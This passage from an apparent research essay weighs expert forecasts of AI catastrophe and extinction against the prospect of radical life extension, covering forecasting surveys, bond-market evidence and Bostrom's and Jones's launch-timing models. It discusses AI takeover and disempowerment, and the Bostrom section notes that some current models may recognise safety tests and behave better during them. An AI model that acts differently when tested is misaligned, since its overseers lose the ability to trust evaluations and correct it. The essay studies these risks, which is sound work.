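The same experts also forecast the risk without assuming any particular level of progress. Their median was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

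These figures all include disasters short of extinction, so none of them is the probability of extinction itself. A disaster that killed 11% of humanity, about 900 million people, would count the same as one that killed everyone. The figures also exclude a peaceful AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless.

The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which covered disasters from any cause by 2100, can help estimate how much of the 10% might be extinction. The median expert gave catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Extinction was therefore between a ninth and a third as likely as catastrophe. If the same proportions applied to LEAP's 10%, the chance of extinction after rapid progress would be between 1% and 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the tournament had different participants and because a hostile AI might pursue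 survivors, unlike most other disasters.

The life expectancy forecast is also far from radical life extension. In the panel's rapid-progress scenario, life expectancy rises from 79 to 95 by 2100, or about two years per decade. That is somewhat faster than the US gain of 13 years between 1946 and 2023, about 1.7 years per decade, but slower than the three years per decade that Olshansky's study called implausible. Under the Gompertz formula, adding 16 years would require cutting the death rate at every age by about three-quarters. Adding six years, as in the slow scenario, would require cutting it by about 40%.

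Even a treatment that most Americans began using in the 2090s could greatly raise life expectancy in 2100, so the median expert evidently doesn't expect a treatment that stops ageing to be in wide use by then. But an expert could have answered 95 while giving a 20% chance to an average lifespan of 150, because a median forecast doesn't show how likely someone thinks an extreme outcome is.

The panel's growth forecasts show how large this difference can be. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. But the median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance that they will grow by at least 10%.

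On the forecasting website Metaculus, 104 forecasters answered a more direct question about much longer lives: when will some country first reach a life expectancy of 100 (*When will any country have a life expectancy at birth*, 2019)? Their median forecast was 2062, with a 25% chance by 2045 and a 35% chance that it would happen after 2075. This is much more optimistic than LEAP, although the first country to reach 100 may be small, rich and far ahead of the United States. Olshansky says in Gizmodo's *Will Our Average Life Expectancy Ever Reach 100* that a life expectancy of 100 "cannot happen in this century for any national population".

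### The forecasters' reasons

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into requiring protections.

The panel expects smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

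They also disagreed about how much of the danger to attribute to AI. After rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some argued that AI will be so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial.

Many panellists expected gains in life expectancy to go mainly to people with high incomes, which would hold down the average. Optimists thought AI would reduce the leading causes of death in ways all Americans could afford. Others pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer, and argued that the United States could catch up. Catching up would not require a treatment for ageing, so an expert could predict a large gain without accepting the argument for radical life extension.

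Forecasters reasoned similarly about infectious disease. Many doubted that AI-discovered drugs would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high even where treatments exist. Several thought AI could help more by reducing poverty. The forecasters' doubts were mostly about whether treatments would reach patients, whereas biologists who are sceptical of radical life extension tend to doubt that medicine can treat ageing at all.

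### Why some groups give much higher numbers

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The table compares this with other estimates. The figures for AI researchers come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

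| Who | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | Mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Safety leaders (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers (median) | Late 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within 10 years | Over 10% |
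| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The safety leaders' answers cover more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. If the whole 25% referred to AI takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, much closer to the other groups' figures.

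Selection probably explains much of the remaining gap. People who think the danger is tiny seldom build a career on preventing it, so they were unlikely to be at the summit. One commenter complained that the guests came mostly from one circle within AI safety. Another suggested checking whether the guest list included the consensus's strongest critics from MIRI, the campaign for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning. That commenter didn't know exactly who had been invited but expected the summit to do only moderately well on this test. Since MIRI is more pessimistic than most, a broader guest list might have produced more high answers as well as more low ones.

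Because of this kind of selection, the safety leaders' median can't be used as an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. But the selection doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong. Cardiologists worry about heart disease more than most people do, partly because they know more about it.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause it. The median answers were 5% and 10%, respectively. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a specific route apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

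Hubinger's estimate combines the most severe outcome with the shortest time frame. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he made it after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best". A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. LEAP's 5% by 2100 is less than 0.1% a year, and it is for a disaster that need not kill everyone.

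Hubinger has seen models that most forecasters have not, which is a reason to take him seriously. But newspapers rarely report a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand, so published statements give a biased picture of opinion inside AI companies. LEAP includes 20 people from five leading AI companies, and in its first three surveys, industry experts as a group answered much like everyone else.

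Public statements can also change as people repeat them. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people survive. But the Forecasting Research Institute writes that he has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

### How good have these forecasters been?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, shown in the last two rows of the table, ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

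The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds, and that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant thought arguing with strangers in an online comment thread was a poor way to settle such complex questions.

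The institute also surveyed the public and found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000,000", than when they answered in percentages. Percentages may encourage people to choose a number between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would lower an estimate of 3% to 0.3%.

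In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an evaluation of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, the median expert had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached it in July 2025.

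Later forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened over 18 months. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, but AI solved 94% in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a feat of this kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

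Todd, who is on the panel, also underestimated progress. He finds that the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

These errors are a good reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario than LEAP's experts did in 2025. The panel has moved in that direction, with the Forecasting Research Institute reporting that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely matter as much as electricity or the car by 2040 rose from 38% to 53% over nine months. But someone who became certain of rapid progress and accepted the panel's other forecasts would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only from 5% to 10%. They would also expect an American life expectancy of 95, well short of 150.

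The experts' beliefs about how capable AI would affect the world are harder to check. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected a delay between AI gaining new abilities and those abilities having much effect on employment and economic growth. That gives some support to cautious forecasts about medicine, but less to cautious forecasts about an attack, because an attack doesn't require AI to be widely adopted.

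In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models for the probability of the same kind of catastrophe as in the LEAP survey. The median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the human experts' figures. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to less ordinary ones. Forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is very different from forecasting an election. The models have also learned from much of the same human writing about AI risk, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

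### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

People's investments, like their survey answers, can be evidence of what they expect from AI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to bring either doom or abundance.

If you expect to be far richer in 20 years, you have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If you expect to be dead in 20 years, you also have less reason to save. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises. A standard economic formula expresses this as:

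real interest rate ≈ ρ + h + θg

Here ρ (rho) measures ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would raise the real interest rate by three percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by one point.

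When Chow and his colleagues wrote, the real rate on 30-year government bonds was low by historical standards, so they concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years. They also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth, as the formula predicts.

By this argument, if markets are wrong, anyone who believes in short timelines could profit by betting that interest rates will rise, for instance by selling long-term bonds short. The bet could pay off years before any catastrophe, as soon as other investors became worried, which answers the common objection that nobody can enjoy winning a bet on the end of the world. A stronger objection is that this might take a long time, and a believer who bet too much could run out of money while waiting.

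In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined how American bonds reacted to major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term rates fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Either would be a strange response to more capable AI, unless the releases were less impressive than investors had hoped or feared. The study covers few releases, and other economic news can move bonds in the same weeks.

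Rates can also fall for reasons the simple formula leaves out. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, even if the economy grows faster. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, other people won't feel rich enough to stop saving. Rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing, so a high rate would not prove that investors expect doom or abundance. Even a rise caused by expectations about AI would not show which of the two they expect.

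Longer life creates another problem for the argument. Most people who expected to live to 150 would probably save more for the extra years, unless they also expected to work longer. The extra saving would push interest rates down. If investors expected both fast growth and much longer lives, rates might therefore stay about where they are.

Interest rates are most useful for testing the boldest predictions. If most investors shared Hubinger's view, the yearly risk of about 1% should add roughly a percentage point to real rates over the next decade, an increase that might be noticeable. LEAP's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would add less than a tenth of a point even if the catastrophe killed everyone, and ordinary movements in the bond market would hide so small an increase.

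## Would a chance of much longer life justify a risk of extinction?

People who take both scenarios seriously must decide how much risk of extinction, if any, the hope of a much longer life is worth. Nick Bostrom, who did much to make human extinction a subject of study, tried to work this out for people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette stays safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by remarking that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

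His calculation takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction is far worse from an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, because it would prevent all those lives as well as end the present ones.

### A test for people alive today

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old and keep it there, which gives the average of 1,400 years calculated earlier. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

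(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit equals the share of the new lifespan that the launch would add, so it depends heavily on how well medicine does.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Risk of death below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

LEAP's median forecast of American life expectancy in 2100 is ten years higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Someone who expected a gain of that size should refuse any extinction risk above 20%.

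The limit also depends on the kind of treatment. By the earlier estimates, a 65-year-old man has about 19 years left. He would have 27 if he aged at half speed, and 69 if his risk of death stopped rising. He could then accept an extinction risk of up to 30% in the first case and 72% in the second without lowering his life expectancy. His limit gets close to Bostrom's 97% only if medicine makes him young again.

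Uncertainty about longevity lowers the limit less than one might expect. If a safe launch had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. Even a 1% chance would give an average of 54 years and a limit of 25%. The arithmetic is the same if only one person in a hundred gets the treatment, although the other 99 would then face the risk for no benefit. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked whether the gamble would still be worthwhile if only billionaires lived to 1,400.

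These high limits come from treating 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. By the same reasoning, a person should be indifferent to a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept such a bet, even if winning also paid $10,000, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

### How long to wait

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom therefore uses his next model to consider when to launch, assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes.

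Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But with 40 years left on average, in the model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Those who die miss the 80% chance of a long life that a launch would have given them, so waiting also lowers each person's chance of a long life by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk started at 50%, a year of research would remove about five points and the loss from waiting would be smaller, so a longer delay would be better.

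The case for launching AGI early is stronger if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are justified when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

Bostrom then adds three complications. People might value each year 3% less than the year before it, which is a discount rate of 3%. Life after the launch might be twice as good as life now. And each extra year might be worth less to someone who already has many. The table shows the best delay when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

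| What the model includes | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding a life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last version, people who started with a risk of 50% or 80% would still launch when it had fallen to about 21%.

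Discounting changes the simple test even more than it changes the best launch time. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 44%. If safety research then cut a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the best delay would be 29 years. If it made no progress, it would be best never to launch.

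Assuming a constant 2.5% chance of death each year makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. Using the real death rate would lengthen the best delay in the example with a 20% risk from eight months to nine or ten years.

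### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom summarises his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because he expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists. Researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and use its abilities to help with the work.

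To illustrate this, he assumes that research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available and 25% a year for the next year. After that, progress slows to between 5% and 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%. On these figures, a pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, and a longer one would add much less. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

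The same assumption gives developers a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research before AGI cuts it by only 5% a year. If the developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

The case for hurrying depends on these rates of progress, which are guesses. Chen and colleagues' AI agents reduced known failures in small models, but a new AGI might have faults that nobody had noticed.

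Bostrom also models tests that partly reveal how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom notes that tests help only if decision-makers will act on the results. They would help less if the system recognised the tests and behaved better during them, as some current models may.

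### What Bostrom says the models leave out

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds, and imagines a single launch date that somebody can choose. In reality no one has that control, and an attempt to delay AI could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later warnings. It might push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

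He considers it safer for a leading developer to pause and use some of its lead for extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

His models also assume that death is the worst possible outcome. One reader objected that an AI loyal to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Allowing for outcomes worse than death would lower every limit, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad those outcomes are.

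### Jones's economic model

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared earlier, had already weighed extinction against the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), he imagines a planner maximising everyone's total well-being over time. AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The risk the planner should accept depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

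| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income would justify only a 7.1% or 2.6% risk of extinction, respectively, because there is a limit to how much well-being money can bring. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both change a person's chance of staying alive. He told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that he was surprised by how much halving mortality raised the acceptable risk.

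A calculation like Bostrom's explains most of the jump. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year and that AI halves it, which raises average life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With his discount rate of 1%, those lives are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 and 1/(0.005 + 0.01) = 67 discounted years. The gain is a quarter of the new total, so longer life alone would justify a risk of 25%. Jones's treatment of longer life differs from Bostrom's simple test mainly in discounting the future and assuming a much smaller gain.

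In Jones's model, a planner who gives more weight to the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%. Jones explains why with a simpler example. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles. A planner who counts every life equally and doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself can reject this result.

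Jones doesn't say whether to stop AI, and he leaves out the possibility that waiting could make it safer. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds this possibility. A coding error affected its first results on pausing. In the corrected version, a pause was best in some cases.

### Do future generations count?

Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of humanity, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people would judge the two differently. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the simple test, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people now if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years. The reader considers this horrible but still better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

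Bostrom replied that the test shows only what raises life expectancy, and that he doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people might be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the chances of death were equal.

Another reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting perspective one part of a more complicated morality and would not defend it as the correct one, but thinks its implications are worth working out. In earlier work he had argued from the impersonal perspective that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

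In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's statement about his perspective a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for haste while disowning the conclusion, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. Bostrom does state his perspective in his subtitle and introduction. But people are likely to remember and repeat his comparison with surgery, which leaves out that perspective and the fact that a failed operation, unlike extinction, doesn't kill the patient's children.

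Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because some people would want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and others an earlier one for their parents'. He accepts that his analysis leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. Even a fairly weak wish of this kind could make a large difference. One reader recalculated the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

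### Matthew Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

People who argue for delay on impersonal grounds usually compare a small reduction in the risk of extinction with a few years of lost progress. If humanity could last for millions of years, the reduction is worth far more. The writer Matthew Barnett objects that this reasoning fits an asteroid better than an AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humans could build one. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible whoever has it, should ask whether those systems would have good lives. Barnett concludes that people who make this argument mostly rely on an unstated preference for the human species, which isn't a utilitarian reason.

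He doesn't deny that a utilitarian could argue for delay, perhaps because AI systems would feel nothing or would cause great suffering. But he complains that advocates of delay rarely present evidence for such claims. Given how little we know, he thinks an AI civilisation could have either more value than ours or less.

Critics reply that people are entitled to want a future that reflects human values, and that they have more in common with their descendants than with an AI. A utilitarian can instead reply that if the future is as large as the usual argument assumes, even a slightly worse expected future under AI would be a greater loss than a decade of delay. Barnett's challenge therefore holds only if the chances of a better and a worse AI civilisation are closely balanced, and nobody has evidence that they are.

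Barnett cares most about people who are already alive, and he measures the harm of delay to them in deaths. If about 68 million people a year die during a ten-year pause, and AI could have saved them all, the pause would cause 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of humanity. Reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would not make up for that. But this comparison depends on the longevity premise as much as Bostrom's does. If AI medicine would have saved only a tenth of those people, the pause would cause the deaths of about 0.8% of humanity, slightly less than the one percentage point of extinction risk it removed.

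### Who has to agree?

Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", although a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a launch would put everyone at risk. Requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks might be too much. He proposes that developers should at least need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He worries that powerful people such as Amodei might read Bostrom's paper as encouragement to go ahead without that consent.

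When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expects the people and institutions that decide to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result, because an operation that improves a patient's prospects is still wrong if the patient refuses it.

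Consent is especially hard to get because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore make the best launch date earlier. A healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer system, but the first launch would affect everyone, whatever date they would prefer.

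People who are dying could say that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. One reader of the paper argued that slower medical progress is a benefit people don't receive, not a harm someone does to them. Another replied that holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation harms the patient, and that a government ban on AI development would be similar. The comparison is strongest if the treatment already works, but nobody has built superintelligence yet, and it might kill people other than the patients it was meant to save.

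### Other ways to live longer

The simple test compares superintelligence with a world in which people keep their 40 years. If ordinary medicine would raise that to 50 and superintelligence to 60, the acceptable risk would fall from 33% to 17%. If medicine could achieve everything that superintelligence could, longer life would not justify any risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which death rates drop to the level of a healthy young adult before superintelligence is launched. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years for people who discount the future less. Bostrom adds that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to survive the wait.

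One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom gave no number in reply, but agreed that such advances would justify launching superintelligence later. He said technical progress had so far been slow. He was also doubtful about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, because very few people want it. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he considered another reason for any pause to come late.

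The argument for hurrying has a serious gap, because designing drugs and choosing their targets may not require a system that could overpower humanity. The drug rentosertib was developed with far weaker AI. If such tools could find most of the treatments for ageing, people could use them while safety research continued. The case for hurrying is stronger if only superintelligence could slow ageing.

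### What if people don't want to live for centuries?

Another reader pointed out that few governments or voters treat radical life extension as a priority. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects most of them to find the question absurd and doubts that they would accept even 1%. He says it would be paternalistic to tell them that they don't understand their own interests. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and Bostrom offers none to support his basic model's assumption about how people value extra centuries.

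On one version of this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A healthy 30-year-old would then have about 40 years to lose and little to gain from living past 70, so only a better quality of life could justify much risk. Bostrom accepts that this view would call for a significantly later launch, but he thinks it confuses age itself with the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. People might want many more years if they stayed healthy and their friends and family were still alive.

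He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf consistently expected them to give up more. This is good evidence that old and sick people value their remaining time more than others assume. But the patients were deciding about months they already expected to have, and none of them had to risk anyone else's life to keep those months.
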